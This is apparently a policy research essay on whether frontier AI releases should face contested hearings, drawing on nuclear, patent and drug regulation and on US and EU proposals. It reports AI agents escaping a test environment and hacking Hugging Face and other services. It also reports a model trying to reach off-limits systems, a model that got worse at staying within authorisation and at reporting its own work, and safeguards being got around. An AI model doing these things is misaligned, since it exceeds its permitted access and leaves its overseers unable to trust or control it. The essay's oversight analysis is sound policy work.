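Triggers work only if somebody recognises that a change has met one. The San Onofre nuclear plant in California is a discouraging precedent. In 2010 and 2011 its operator, Southern California Edison, replaced the steam generators in two reactors under the 50.59 rule, without a licence amendment. A tube in one of the new generators leaked in January 2012, and inspectors found premature wear in both units. The NRC later attributed the wear to vibration caused by the design changes. Edison decided in 2013 to close the plant.

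According to the NRC's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, the flaw that shut the plant dated from the design phase. Nobody had recognised it, so Edison's 50.59 evaluation didn't consider it. Inspectors who reviewed Edison's evaluations after the leak found that the company hadn't properly documented the NRC's approval of a method used in its stress calculations. This violation was minor because the NRC had approved the method.

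NRC staff concluded that Edison had not needed an amendment, but a former senior NRC official disagreed. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*, the official told the agency's inspector general that Edison should have applied for one and that the NRC would not have approved the design. Utility Dive reports, more cautiously, that an amendment review might have found the flaw. This is one person's opinion after the event. But Edison may have applied the rule correctly even though a closer review would have caught the problem. That possibility would be more worrying for AI, because better compliance with the rule wouldn't have helped.

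An AI developer could make the same kind of mistake honestly. Suppose an update makes a chatbot much better at breaking into computer networks, but the approved tests cover only biological weapons. All the scores stay within the limits, and the developer truthfully certifies that nothing relevant has changed. A less honest developer could more easily test half-heartedly and report a score of 39 when the limit is 40.

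Independent testing would help with the half-hearted developer. The regulator's staff could run unpublished tests and choose some releases at random for a fuller examination, but they would have to do so promptly. World Nuclear News reports that the inspector general found NRC staff often reviewed operators' reports of changes well after the recommended 90 days, sometimes a year or more late, and an AI model could have several successors in that time.

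To catch unforeseen dangers, the tribunal could require a closer look whenever a model improved sharply on general tests, even if its scores on the listed dangers barely moved. A rise like the one on ARC-AGI-3 would qualify. But developers release new models largely because they are better, so many releases could meet this test. If half of a developer's seven annual releases set off a 45-day hearing, it would spend about 158 days a year in hearings. More sensitive triggers would miss fewer dangers but bring the scheme closer to a hearing for every release.

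Outsiders could report changes that the developer and the regulator had missed, provided they had a quick way to get a ruling. The environmental group Friends of the Earth asked for a hearing on San Onofre in June 2012, arguing that Edison should have obtained an amendment. The NRC's commissioners referred that part of the petition to their staff as a request for enforcement. In October 2015, more than two years after Edison had decided to close the plant, the staff issued a revised decision that dismissed the requested action as moot.

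An AI law would have to give a researcher in that position a right to a ruling within weeks. It should also set a lower standard than the NRC does for reopening a closed record, because she could seldom meet the NRC's standard before testing the model. A credible sign that a release lay outside the approved limits should be enough to get her access to the model. Sometimes she would have no such sign until the public was using the model, because a dangerous ability would appear only when users tried something no tester had thought of.

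## The case for releasing first and hearing challenges afterwards

Some dangers will appear only after a model is in use, however thorough the hearing before release. A legislature could therefore skip that hearing and let outsiders challenge models after release, so that hearings don't delay releases. There would probably be fewer hearings too, because most people wouldn't bring a case without some evidence of a problem.

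Intervenors could also gather evidence more easily. Before release, an intervenor needs an order to see the model, and in a 45-day hearing she might have 18 days to test it. After a general release, she can open an account, spend three months looking for a way around the safeguards and file a challenge if she finds one. She would see only what customers see. The developer could also close her account for breaking its terms of use, so the law would have to protect good-faith testers.

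A hearing after release helps a challenger only if someone has to rule on the challenge and can restrict the model if she wins. Existing procedures in nuclear and patent law differ widely on both points.

### Reactor changes that take effect before the hearing

In the summer of 1980 the NRC let the operator of Three Mile Island vent radioactive krypton gas from the reactor that had partly melted down the year before. Local opponents had asked for a hearing first. In November, after the venting was finished, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC should have held the hearing before allowing the gas to be released.

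Congress responded in 1983 by letting the NRC put a licence amendment into effect while a hearing request is pending, if the agency finds that the amendment involves "no significant hazards consideration". Under the NRC's regulations, the amendment must not significantly increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident the agency has already evaluated, create the possibility of a new kind of accident, or significantly reduce a margin of safety. The staff normally publish a proposed finding and take comments for 30 days. If somebody requests a hearing and the staff confirm their finding, the plant can make the change at once and the licensing board hears the case afterwards. If the staff find a significant hazard, the hearing comes first.

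The opponent can still present evidence and get a ruling, and a board that agrees with her can undo the amendment. But the regulations don't let her ask the board to review the finding, so the NRC staff alone decide whether the hearing comes before or after the change.

An AI regulator could let developers release updates before challenges are heard, if the model stays on the developer's servers. If the tribunal later ruled against an update, the developer could switch its customers back to the earlier version, probably within hours, which is easier than removing new equipment from a reactor.

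The House and Senate negotiators who settled the 1983 law told the NRC to be especially careful about acting before a hearing on amendments with irreversible consequences, because a later hearing would come too late to matter. In 1986 a federal appeals court held that the NRC had wrongly used the procedure to let the Diablo Canyon plant in California store more spent fuel before a hearing.

### Petitions to act against a licensee

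Under section 2.206 of the NRC's regulations, anyone can ask the agency to modify, suspend or revoke a licence it has already granted. The petitioner doesn't need standing. A group of NRC staff reviews the petition and a senior official decides. The agency aims to issue a proposed decision within 120 days of acknowledging that it will consider the request.

People who file these petitions almost never get what they ask for. In a 2017 audit, the NRC's inspector general found that the agency had not issued an order in response to any of the 38 petitions it received in fiscal years 2013 to 2016. Some may have been weak, and others may have led the staff to fix a problem without an order. But a petitioner who loses can't appeal to the Commission, and federal courts have generally treated a refusal as an enforcement decision they can't review. The staff handled Friends of the Earth's complaint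 about San Onofre as one of these petitions.

A similar petition to an AI regulator would be cheap and would delay nobody. But it would probably fail nearly every time, because the officials deciding it would often be the same ones who had not objected to the model earlier.

### Contesting a patent after the government grants it

Patent challengers have a much stronger right. Since 2012, a company has been able to contest a patent that the US Patent and Trademark Office granted to a rival before the office's tribunal, the Patent Trial and Appeal Board. In the main procedure, inter partes review, the challenger argues that earlier patents or publications show the invention was not new or was obvious. The patent stays in force during the review.

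The owner has three months to answer the petition, and the office then has up to three months to decide whether to open a review. To get a review, the challenger must show a reasonable likelihood of winning on at least one of the patent's claims. If the office opens one, three judges normally have 12 months to decide, or up to 18 for good cause. The challenger only has to prove her case on the balance of probabilities, while a court would require clear and convincing evidence. In most reviews that reach a final decision, the board cancels at least some of the claims.

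The procedure also keeps the number of cases manageable. The office grants more than 300,000 patents a year and receives fewer than 2,000 petitions against them, because challengers contest only the patents that matter to them. Frontier models are few and prominent, so outsiders would challenge a much larger share of them, though they probably wouldn't challenge every minor update.

The patent timetable would be too slow for AI. A challenge takes about 18 months from petition to decision, and at its recent pace OpenAI would release ten more models in that time. The law also lets the patent office's director refuse a review even when the petition is strong, and the challenger generally can't appeal. In October 2025 the director personally took over these decisions from panels of judges, after a year in which the office had begun turning away many more petitions. To give outsiders a real chance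 to challenge a release, an AI law should require the tribunal to open any case that meets the test.

Most patent challengers are companies with something to gain, often because the patent's owner has sued them. A rival AI developer would have the money and skill to test a competitor's model, and a commercial reason to exaggerate what it found. A tribunal could accept such a challenge if independent testers could reproduce the result. Patent law stops a challenger that loses in a final decision from trying again on grounds it raised or reasonably could have raised, and an AI tribunal would need a similar rule.

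### The American proposals

Recent American proposals resemble the 2.206 procedure more than patent review, because officials decide whether a case starts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, is the most detailed. Senate negotiators discussed a plan in September but hadn't published a text when Stan described it. The details of Anthropic's October draft come from press reports, including CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

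| Proposal | Who may start a case | Who decides | What they must show | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The commerce secretary | The secretary, with court review of final orders | Imminent catastrophic risk, on "adequate evidence" if the developer asks for a hearing | 45 days for a provisional order, then renewable orders of 90 days |
| Senate plan | The government | The government, then a federal court if the company sues | That the model is unsafe; no standard of proof reported | None reported |
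| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department | A federal judge in Washington | Foreseeable, imminent risk above a set level of harm; no standard of proof reported | None reported |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could suspend a model on a preliminary view of the risk, but would first have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. If the secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing. If it waited until the last day, the secretary would have until 10 April to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order would expire on 15 April at the latest, leaving the secretary five days to issue a final one. A final order issued on 15 April would run until 14 July unless the secretary renewed it on fresh findings.

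The secretary carries the burden of proof at the hearing but may choose the hearing officer. "Adequate evidence" is a low standard. The bill doesn't define it, but in federal contracting the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief. Except for constitutional claims, a court could review only a final order. It would decide whether the secretary had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, not whether the model was dangerous.

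Developers would find a suspension order hard to avoid. It would cover modified versions of the model and, by default, any later model trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. Violations could cost $10 million a day. The secretary could limit an order to particular customers, uses or means of access, and could stop the developer from using the model internally.

Only the developer can request the hearing. The secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a researcher who reported a danger might not learn that the government had acted on it. The only way into the process from outside government is through the auditors that the largest developers must hire. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary must then consider an order but doesn't have to issue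 one.

Anthropic's draft has a similar 72-hour rule and would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The biggest difference is that the government could block a model only with a judge's approval, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* explains. That would ease Castro's worry about political misuse of a veto, but the model would stay in use while the department prepared its case and the judge considered it. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary issue an order first and defend it afterwards, which is safer if the model is dangerous but also makes the power easier to abuse.

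The Senate plan falls in between. According to Stan, it would have required developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block some releases. A developer whose release was blocked could then have gone to federal court. The negotiators were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who would run the safety tests.

As far as their published details show, none of these proposals would give a researcher a way to get a ruling if she thought the secretary had wrongly left a model on the market. She probably couldn't sue over the failure to act either, since American courts generally won't review an agency's decision not to enforce.

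### Congress since the November elections

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. She released a summary of the new version on 19 November but had not released the text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The reported changes would let states keep stronger laws, require more incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models, but they would not let an outsider start a case.

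Another House bill, Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to report certain incidents within 15 days, after which the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends in January. It covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. It might therefore not have applied to the breach that preceded it, in which an OpenAI agent running an internal test with an unreleased model got into the AI platform Hugging Face.

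House Republicans also hope an AI bill from the summer will pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill would give CAISI, the government's testing centre, $100 million a year. It may be a different bill from the FRONTIER Act.

Next year's Democratic majorities won't be enough on their own to enact licensing. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points out that Democrats face both President Trump's veto and the filibuster, and disagree among themselves about licensing. Those obstacles favour bills with support from both parties, and the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act both had Republican sponsors when introduced. So if Congress passes anything soon, it is more likely to let officials stop a model after release than to require a licence with contested hearings.

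### What the European Commission can do

The European Union already has a law of this kind, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or order a recall. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

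The Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it restricts a model. In an urgent case, it can act first and hear the developer afterwards. It may also accept binding promises from the developer instead of issuing an order. The developer can challenge the final decision in the EU courts.

The scientific panel, independent experts whom the Commission selects, can issue a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give its reasons, and the alert can lead the Commission to evaluate the model, but the Commission may decide to do nothing. An alert is still better than a 2.206 petition, because experts with an official role are harder to ignore than a member of the public. A researcher outside the panel could send it her findings and hope it used them, but she couldn't take part in any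 case that followed.

The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge whether alerts lead to action. The law sets no general deadline for deciding how to respond to an alert.

### Letting an outsider start the case

An American bill could let outsiders bring challenges and still keep most of the emergency procedure. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a chatbot plan an attack on a power grid. She files her method confidentially with an independent tribunal, which has seven days to check whether it works. If it does, the tribunal must open a case, give her any further access she needs and rule within 45 days. Meanwhile it can order the developer to block the dangerous use. If no one can reproduce her result, the claim ends after the first week.

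A 45-day deadline is more realistic after release than before it, because the researcher would do most of her testing before she filed. The deadline would also protect the public, who are exposed to the model while the case continues, whereas before release it protects the developer from delay. If severe misuse occurred on average once per thousand days, an invented rate, the chance of at least one incident before the ruling would be about 4 per cent if the case took 45 days and 31 per cent if it took a year.

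The developer would therefore gain from every postponement, just as it would in a pre-release hearing if the tribunal's failure to rule counted as approval. The tribunal could counter this by restricting the disputed use until the developer provided any overdue documents or access.

### Harm that no ruling can undo

This approach fails when a release can't be undone, as with the krypton at Three Mile Island. Published weights are the clearest case, because people will have copied the files within hours. The FRONTIER Act counts publishing weights as a substantial modification, so the developer would need to assess the catastrophic risk and publish a report by the time the files went online. That creates a record but doesn't delay the release. A later emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly acted together with them, but apparently not a stranger who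 had already downloaded the files and worked alone.

Export law is unlikely to fill the gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the Biden years, explained that US export controls generally don't cover software that anyone may freely copy. Even if Congress changed that, an export ban would do little about copies already abroad.

Models that stay on the developer's servers can cause irreversible harm too. If a chatbot has given somebody a workable plan for a biological weapon, or an agent has stolen a hospital's data, suspending the model won't take back the plan or make the data secret again. A challenge after release can only stop further harm, so it works best against dangers that build up over many uses and worst against a single catastrophe. The closed testing and safeguards that precede release would have to guard against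 the catastrophe.

A third difficulty is that a model becomes harder to suspend the longer it is in use. Hospitals, banks and software companies build products around it, and suspending it would interrupt their work. These customers could describe their losses to the tribunal exactly, while the intervenor could only estimate a risk, so judges would be under pressure to keep the model available.

Drug regulation shows how slow withdrawal can be even when the evidence is strong. In March 2019 a large trial found no benefit from Makena, a drug doctors had prescribed since 2011 to prevent premature birth. FDA staff proposed withdrawing it in October 2020. The manufacturer used its right to a hearing, which took place two years later, and the FDA withdrew approval in April 2023. Doctors could keep prescribing Makena until then. Once a product is on sale, the right to a hearing mostly protects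 the seller, unless the law lets a regulator or tribunal restrict the product while the case is pending.

### Staged release, interim suspension and liability

Supporters of releasing first have some good replies, though most of them cover only certain kinds of release.

A developer could release a model first to customers whose identity it has checked, and widen access only if no serious challenge arrives within, say, 30 days. Fewer people could misuse the model during that period, and fewer businesses would depend on it if the tribunal had to intervene. This suits a hosted model with a new ability. It is less useful for an agent that can break into computers, because one careless customer could be enough to cause serious harm. A developer of a downloadable model could offer it from its own servers first and publish the weights later. Outsiders could then test the model while a ruling could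 still block publication of the weights, but supporters of releasing first would have to accept that this delays the downloadable release.

Interim suspension works for hosted models, whether the developer has released them to a few customers or to everyone. It can also stop a developer from using a model internally if the government finds out about the danger, though an outsider seldom would. The US government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, so suspension is possible in practice. If a model's files can be downloaded, suspension can only limit how many more copies the developer hands out.

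The tribunal would need a rule for when to suspend a model. Let *h* be the daily chance that the model causes a catastrophe, *L* the resulting loss and *c* the daily cost of suspension. Suspension is worthwhile in expectation if *hL* is greater than *c*. If suspending a popular model cost $20 million a day, the risk of a $1 billion catastrophe would justify suspension only if the daily chance were above 2 per cent. For a $1 trillion pandemic, a daily chance above one in 50,000 would be enough.

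So a law that requires an "imminent" danger shouldn't demand the same probability for every harm. Narrow orders are also valuable under this rule because they can be justified at lower probabilities. If blocking only the chatbot's answers on dangerous biology cost $200,000 a day, a one-in-5,000 daily chance of even the $1 billion catastrophe would justify the order.

Frequent releases should make suspending a model less disruptive. The developer's previous model will often be only a couple of months old, and customers could go back to it while the tribunal considered the new one. The law could require developers to keep the previous model running until the challenge period ended. Some customers' software would work badly with the older model, and switching back would not help if both models had the same flaw.

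Liability is the only reply that applies to every kind of release, including published weights. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to test more carefully before anyone files a challenge. Trahan's CLAIM Act, a discussion draft described in the National Law Review, would let people sue a developer when its AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person to do. That would fit an agent that breaks into a company's network, but it fits less well when a chatbot helps a terrorist, because the most obvious crime is the terrorist's.

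Liability also works better for ordinary harm than for the worst cases. If a stranger alters a downloaded model and uses it in an attack, the victims may struggle to show that the original developer caused their losses. No developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter developers less than the size of the harm warrants. American nuclear operators face a similar problem, and the law requires them to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. An AI law could do the same. Insurers might then insist on tests that a regulator had not thought to require, but they would have little experience on which to base their premiums.

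## Whether releases could wait, and which ones need a hearing

A 45-day hearing before release is too slow only if the release can't be delayed by 45 days. Developers set their own release dates, and in 2026 some releases were delayed for weeks, either by the developer's choice or because the US government intervened. The 53-day average between OpenAI's releases therefore depends partly on incentives and rules that a legislature could change.

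### The case for waiting

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public and should do the same for frontier models. Cars are a poor example, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles. Under Sexton's proposal, either CAISI, the government's testing centre, or licensed private auditors would vet models, and any model that failed would stay off the market. Sexton points out that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Great American AI Act requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

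He says he doesn't want to slow AI development, and he admits that agencies such as the FDA can take years while developers release models within months. He therefore wants decisions to be "time-bound and reversible" as far as possible. He would also let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model before everyone else.

Sexton's best argument is that the government already holds up models, but unpredictably. On 12 June it suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials. Officials later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. A developer might well prefer a known 45-day wait. Sexton wants the vetting to be transparent enough for the public to understand the decision, but he proposes no hearing where outsiders could dispute it.

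Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow development itself. In June he called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September, he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could now greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to make models behave as intended. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

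This supports release hearings less than it might seem to. If every model waits 45 days but the developer keeps training at the same speed, customers get each model 45 days later and new ones still arrive just as often. Elon Musk made a similar distinction in response to Amodei. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

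A government would have to limit training to gain a year or two. Amodei moved toward such limits in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed speed limits to stop AI systems from taking over the development of their successors entirely. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A release hearing gains only a few weeks, in which people can test one model, repair its safeguards and prepare for what it can do.

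### The case against waiting

Delaying a release costs developers money. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay whose author was about to join OpenAI, explains that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink.

A delay hurts a developer more if its competitors don't have to wait too. If a tribunal held one developer's model for 45 days while everyone else released freely, the typical seven-week lead would shrink to about four days. If every frontier model waited 45 days, the leader would keep its seven-week lead. etnet's *【ＡＩ】彭博經濟研究：OpenAI推遲模型發布，凸顯人工智能安全競爭成本* (2026) reports a related view from Bloomberg analysts, who said of OpenAI's cancelled October release that repeated delays cost more when customers can already buy comparable models.

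Contested hearings can delay releases unfairly, because intervenors choose which models to challenge. The law could reduce this unfairness by giving every model that meets the trigger the same waiting period, but that would also delay models that nobody wanted to contest.

Waiting also postpones the benefits. According to Hyperdimensional, developers learn to improve safeguards by watching large numbers of people use a model, and society finds out what a general-purpose technology is good for by trying it. The essay also warns that if only a few powerful organisations have the best models, they will become more powerful still. These are strong arguments against restricting a model indefinitely to a hundred approved companies, which is what the author feared in June, but they are weaker against a 45-day wait, especially if some customers can use the model in the meantime.

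The remaining objection is that other countries won't wait. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei also says that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on chip exports, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and thinks the lead may be larger than Amodei believes.

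AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to draw on. Delaying releases would have some of the same effect, since a company can't distil a model it can't yet use, but it would do nothing to prevent theft from the developer's servers.

### How long OpenAI held models back in 2026

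OpenAI published enough dates in 2026 to show how long a leading developer will wait when it decides to.

| What waited | Why | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The July incident involving Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same incident, and warning signs about Astra | Until 28 August |
| GPT-6 Astra | A possible critical level of cyber ability | 27 days from first warning to rollout |
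| Training of the most capable models | An agent got limited internet access in September | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | It was worse at staying within its instructions | Never released |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the two-week pause and dates the first finding on Astra to 7 August. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, with some smaller experiments still on hold.

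OpenAI paused training for the second time after spotting a problem on 20 September, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. The pause ended on 1 October. In the same period, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who works on safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had got worse in two respects, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026). These were staying within what the user had authorised and telling the user what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

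These delays show that a leading company can wait several weeks in a competitive market. GPT-6.2 arrived 75 days after GPT-6, 22 days longer than OpenAI's earlier average gap. Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new model than they would have with an October release. A 45-day hearing would have delayed them by roughly that much at most. OpenAI said its security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but in November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had also postponed its stock market listing until 2027, though Bloomberg gives no reason for the postponement.

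But the 27 days are easy to misread. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's release but hasn't published the original date, so outsiders can't tell how much later than planned the model came out. Some of that time would have gone on testing anyway. A training pause also differs from a release delay, because the company can keep selling its existing models throughout.

More importantly, OpenAI chose when each delay began and ended. Its own staff decided when the safeguards were good enough, and the company could plan its launch around that decision. A tribunal would take away that control, and its delays might be longer. Companies also have little experience with this kind of wait. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that Astra might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. The year's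 record is good evidence that companies can bear a wait of about six weeks, but it includes almost no evidence about a six-month wait.

Voluntary delays may still not be enough. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. A developer under more financial pressure than OpenAI might have released GPT-6.1.

### How long a wait stays useful

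Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose files anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months. This limits what a tribunal can prevent by holding back one closed model. If the scheme doesn't cover developers of open models, people will be able to download something about as capable within roughly four months of when the closed model would have come out. For about the last 32 months of a three-year hearing, the tribunal would be holding back a model whose abilities were already freely available. A 45-day hearing would take up a little over a third of the four-month lag.

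The estimate describes general ability, so a particular dangerous skill could reach open models sooner or later. The lag might also grow if closed models came out later, because open developers would have to wait to distil them. But even if the lag doubled to eight months, a hearing of a year or more on a single closed model would have little point.

A four-month lead can still help if defenders use a model like Astra to repair many software flaws before attackers have an open model that finds them. In testing, Astra found two unknown flaws in widely used browser software, and OpenAI was reporting them to the software's maintainers. Withholding the model from defenders during a hearing would waste the lead, so limited release to approved defenders should normally continue. OpenAI did something similar by offering Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. A four-month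 lead helps much less against biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer.

### Counting the hearings

If a legislature accepts a wait of about six weeks, it still has to decide which events justify one. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds for cyber capability, High and Critical. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, the first model it treated as High. In September it decided that Astra was Critical, meaning roughly that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It released three other models in between. Requiring a hearing for every release would have meant five hearings in about seven months, while requiring one only for the first model to reach each cyber threshold would have meant two.

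The count also includes other dangers. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, which makes three first crossings in about 14 months. That is between two and three a year, although three events are too few for a reliable rate.

A legislature could also require a hearing before each large training run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that regulators might eventually approve these runs in advance, and noted that the few companies capable of them carried them out "only once or twice a year". It has since become harder to say what counts as a run. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but the company was also planning large reinforcement learning runs for later versions. An intervenor could argue that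 each of these is a new run, over a developer's objection that they only continue the original.

| Trigger | Hearings a year for one developer | Days of waiting, at 45 days each |
|---|---|---|
| Every release | About 7 | 315 |
| First crossing of a capability threshold | 2 or 3 | 90 to 135 |
| Each large training run | 1 or 2, on Belfield's 2024 figure | 45 to 90 |
| An incident serious enough to halt training | 2 at OpenAI in 2026 | 90 |

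Suppose each day of waiting costs a developer and its customers $20 million, an invented figure. Hearings on every release would then cost them $6.3 billion a year, and hearings only on threshold crossings would cost $1.8 billion to $2.7 billion. Belfield expected regulators to deal with five to ten companies. If they all matched OpenAI's pace, there would be 35 to 70 hearings a year for every release, or 10 to 30 for threshold crossings alone. The lower range is comparable with the NRC's expected load of about 15.

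A threshold trigger also reserves hearings for the releases with the most to dispute, because reasonable people can disagree about whether the safeguards for the new level are strong enough. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An intervenor could fairly ask whether 91.5 per cent is enough for a model at the Critical level, and how much the company's other safeguards add.

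### Problems with relying on thresholds

A hearing would delay a release much less if it opened at the first warning than if it opened when the developer confirmed the rating. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September and began the rollout two days later. A 45-day hearing that opened on confirmation would have ended on 15 October, six weeks after the actual release. One that opened at the first warning, on 7 August, would have ended on 20 September, about two and a half weeks after the release. But with the earlier start, the intervenor would begin before the developer had finished the safeguards. The tribunal could hear contentions about the model's abilities first and take up the safeguards when the developer was ready, though the intervenor would then have little time to test them.

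Developers would also have a reason not to report warning signs if a report automatically opened a hearing. OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical before it was sure, and such a rule would discourage that caution. The regulator's staff would have to run their own threshold tests, and the law could make the consequences of hiding a warning sign much worse than those of reporting one that turned out to be false.

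OpenAI's thresholds will also run out. Its framework has two levels in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI appears to have reached three of the six. A law that required a hearing at each remaining level would produce at most three more hearings for the company, however much more dangerous its later models became. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework for future models, but a legislature shouldn't let developers decide when to add thresholds. The law could require a hearing after any large rise in dangerous ability, even above the top level.

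Finally, these thresholds measure what a model can do, not how it behaves. In a test that OpenAI based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to get into off-limits systems in 56 per cent of runs. Astra never tried, although it was the more capable attacker. A later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was better at difficult tasks but worse at keeping to its limits. OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical, so a rule that covers only first crossings would probably have missed the later version. Under an approved framework, a short conformity check could catch this kind of decline by comparing each model's behaviour with its predecessor's, and serious cases could go to the tribunal.

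### Harm before release

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name. One was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release, according to OpenAI's incident update (2026). A law requiring a hearing before each release would not have applied to that prototype.

A release hearing would also examine the wrong conditions. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If that is right, the danger came from running capable models without those safeguards, which evaluators often have to do to measure what a model can do. A tribunal could approve the released version of a model with good reason without knowing how the developer had tested it.

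A developer can also keep using a model internally while its release is on hold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its own models. During a 45-day hearing, a developer could use the disputed model to build the next one, and might use it more because it couldn't sell access. The tribunal could at least attach conditions to internal use. After its first warning about Astra, OpenAI started monitoring all internal use of the model with tools, and a tribunal could require similar monitoring until it ruled.

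Developers run far too many experiments for a hearing on each. Outsiders could more usefully contest the arrangements that apply to every experiment, such as how the developer isolates its test systems, who monitors them and when staff must shut them down. Hyperdimensional similarly favors regulating the developer over the individual model, partly because internal use matters and partly because future models may change daily. A hearing on a safety framework could cover these arrangements, and the tribunal could reopen them after a serious incident.

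Incidents in testing would make standing easier to decide. If a developer's agents hacked a company, that company would have suffered a specific harm, so it would have a strong claim to take part in the hearing. It would also have its own evidence in its system records.

The law would need to set a high threshold for triggering a hearing. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A hearing for each would overwhelm any tribunal, and many of the incidents may have been minor. The law could reserve hearings for cases where agents broke into someone else's systems or where the developer had to halt training, and let the tribunal hear related cases together. It would also have to require developers to report such incidents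 quickly to the regulator and to those affected, because an organisation that doesn't know its intruder was an AI agent can't ask for a hearing.

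## What a hearing adds to closed expert review, and whether outsiders could prepare in time

A six-week wait is easier to defend if the hearing reveals something that government testers would have missed on their own. Nuclear licensing has the longest record of intervenors and agency experts examining the same applications, though the results are hard to interpret.

### How often nuclear intervenors win

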